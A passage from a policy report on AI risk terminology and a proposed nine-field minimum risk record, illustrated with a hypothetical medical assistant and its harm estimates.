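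People tend to disagree more about categories that call for judgement. The four people who sorted the AI Act's requirements agreed most about duties to keep documents and least about those involving AI-specific sources of risk. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two people classified 150 incidents involving children and agreed more on the type of harm than on how the AI had failed. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, however, the three people disagreed most about harm, and two of them had much less background in that subject than the third.

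Better instructions help annotators agree, but only up to a point. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, refined their categories over nine rounds, in which volunteers made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. They do not expect annotators ever to agree perfectly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that definitions and examples reduced differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experience.

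People can also agree on a category of little use. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) asked 26 workers to classify 130 risks from AI agents in the workplace. When the workers used the Repository's domains, 52% of their choices fell into "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A family doctor classifying a case of wrongly prescribed medication commented that the Repository emphasised the technical failure instead of the risk to patients. The researchers were comparing the Repository with a classification they had designed for workplace agents, so the test probably favoured their own. But the doctor's comment would apply equally to C's heart attack patients.

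Broader risk categories also make companies appear to disclose more. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents and checked whether the company involved had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. When they used 24 risk types, they found no matching disclosure in 50% of cases. That figure fell to 42% with the seven broader domains, and to 26% when any disclosed AI harm counted as a match. Two regulators using different levels of detail could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same companies.

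None of these studies had a developer, a deployer and a regulator classify the same cases. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) did study ordinary practitioners in *Self-Service or Not?*, giving 78 employees of a large company an online tool for applying the AI Act's risk classes. Of the 67 who used the final version, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. The study did not measure whether different people would put the same system in the same class.

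### What shared terms could achieve

A fixed list of categories makes trends much easier to follow. Jaworski and Sutton let a language model make up its own labels for AI risks in company reports, and it produced 107 labels for 96 passages. Many were slight variations, such as two labels for AI-related fraud. The researchers could reduce them to eight themes by hand, but doing that every year would be impractical.

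In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues treat climate reporting as a precedent. Companies used to describe climate risks in inconsistent language and formats. In 2017 an international task force issued recommendations, which were later incorporated into mandatory standards. The paper cites research on British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the UK required them to report emissions. This is encouraging, but the companies had a legal duty to report a quantity that has a common physical unit, so the precedent is better evidence for agreed measurement than for agreed terms.

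Shared terms may help deployers most. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* that health care providers and retailers often know general standards for business conduct better than specialist AI terms. Under the UN's principles on business and human rights, for example, companies judge the severity of a harm by how many people it affects, how serious it is and whether anyone can put it right. A deployer could apply those criteria without knowing how the developer trains its models.

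### Objections to standard terms

Terms often differ because people use them for different purposes. SEC rules require companies to disclose risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of incidents that harmed society more broadly, for instance by damaging democratic processes. If everyone adopted the investors' definition, many harms to other people would go unrecorded. This is a good reason not to impose a single definition of risk, but the parties can still share a record. For example, C can keep its financial risk register and also tell A how many patients were injured.

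Standards can also fix ideas too early. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO reviews its standards only every five years and that the existing AI risk standards predate general-purpose AI. Only 7% of the frameworks in the Repository cover risks from several AI agents interacting, so a standard list drawn from typical frameworks would have left out the agents that B uses to arrange transport. Abercrombie and colleagues argue that a classification of harms from new technology has to stay flexible. But if the categories keep changing, people cannot compare risks from one year to the next.

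Golpayegani and colleagues found a partial solution to the problem of changing terms while the AI Act was going through seven published versions. The general concepts hardly changed, but the specific terms did, so they kept the two in separate vocabularies. A standard could similarly fix the fields of a risk record but allow the list of risks to be revised. Each record would have to state which edition of the list it used, and somebody would have to reclassify old cases when the list changed.

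Whoever defines the terms influences what people notice. A category called "user error" would direct attention to C's nurses, while "model failure" would direct it to A. Abercrombie and colleagues observe that existing classifications tend to reflect their creators' goals and biases. Most of Allison-Hope's co-authors worked at Google, which would benefit if international standards reduced the number of slightly different rules, as they expect. Their argument may still be right, but patients and nurses should have a say in the terms too. Abercrombie and colleagues recruited more than 25 volunteers through an open call, although nobody outside the group had tested the result when they published it. Without common terms, each developer would define its own, so the problem would remain.

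Translation may be enough if the parties only need to understand each other's procedures. For example, a table can show that NIST's "map" resembles another framework's "identify". But matching every pair of the Repository's 74 frameworks would take 2,701 tables, while linking each framework to one common set of terms would take 74.

Using the same term can also cause confusion. Schnitzer and colleagues found that the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define "safety component" differently, so someone who knows one definition could misapply the other without noticing. A translation table can match the names of procedures but not quantities, because it can't convert a count of wrong answers into a count of injuries.

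### A minimum risk record

These objections make a single complete vocabulary look unrealistic. A short record that everyone fills in the same way is more feasible, and each party could keep its own terms for other purposes. The nine fields below draw on laws, standards and research, none of which requires all nine. The entries describe the clinics' assistant over six months.

| Field | Entry for the assistant | Existing requirement or recommendation |
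|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The assistant tells a patient who is having a heart attack to wait, and the delay causes lasting heart damage | AI Act, Article 9, requires providers of high-risk systems to identify risks |
| System version | Assistant 4.2, with A's December model and version 7 of B's filter | AI Act, Article 11, requires technical documentation; AIRO has a field for it |
| People exposed | 2,400 patients with signs of a heart attack | Guide 51 includes exposure in the probability of harm; the UN's principles consider the number of people affected |
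| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2026 | Mengesha and colleagues' method for estimating harm rates uses one |
| Baseline | Nurses alone in 2024: 15 lasting injuries among 2,500 similar patients, or 0.6% | Ziosi and colleagues recommend stating it when a company reports marginal risk |
| Estimate with uncertainty | 12 lasting injuries, or 0.5%; plausible range 0.3% to 0.9% | The AI Act defines risk by probability and severity; Ziosi and colleagues recommend explaining uncertainty |
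| Safeguards assumed | B's filter checks every answer; nurses check all telephone answers but no website answers | AI Act, Article 9, requires providers to mitigate risks; Ziosi and colleagues recommend assessing whether existing safeguards are adequate |
| Responsible party | C's medical director for the record and the nurses; B for the filter; A for announcing model changes | ISO 31000 gives top management ultimate responsibility; the EU's code of practice requires providers to allocate responsibility for systemic risk |
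| Trigger for review | A new model, filter or type of input; eight dangerous answers in a month; otherwise 31 December 2026 | Ziosi and colleagues recommend clear criteria for updating risk management |

The AI Act's requirements in the table cover only high-risk systems, are not yet in force, and will leave much for the parties to decide. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act's criteria are often abstract and leave part of the concrete assessment to the provider or deployer. Existing rules give the least support for the number of people exposed, the period and the baseline, all of which C needs to calculate a change in risk.

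Suppose that C's next half-yearly record shows 21 lasting injuries among 3,000 patients. The number of injuries has risen by 75%, but the rate has risen only from 0.5% to 0.7%. The plausible range for the new rate is about 0.4% to 1.1%, which overlaps the old range, so chance could explain the increase. If the record also shows that nurses now check only half of the telephone answers, C should look at its own staffing before attributing the increase to A's model.

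The parties would have to describe each field consistently. For safeguards, they could draw on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a database that classifies 2,206 measures from 47 frameworks by who should act, when and against which risk. The same project has proposed PRIMER, a standard for describing such measures.

No single party could complete the record, and some fields may remain unknown. Writing "unknown" is more useful than leaving a field out, because the other parties can then see what information is missing and who might have it. For a biological attack, the parties might have to write "unknown" for the estimate, but they could still record the scenario, the safeguards and who is responsible for reviewing them.
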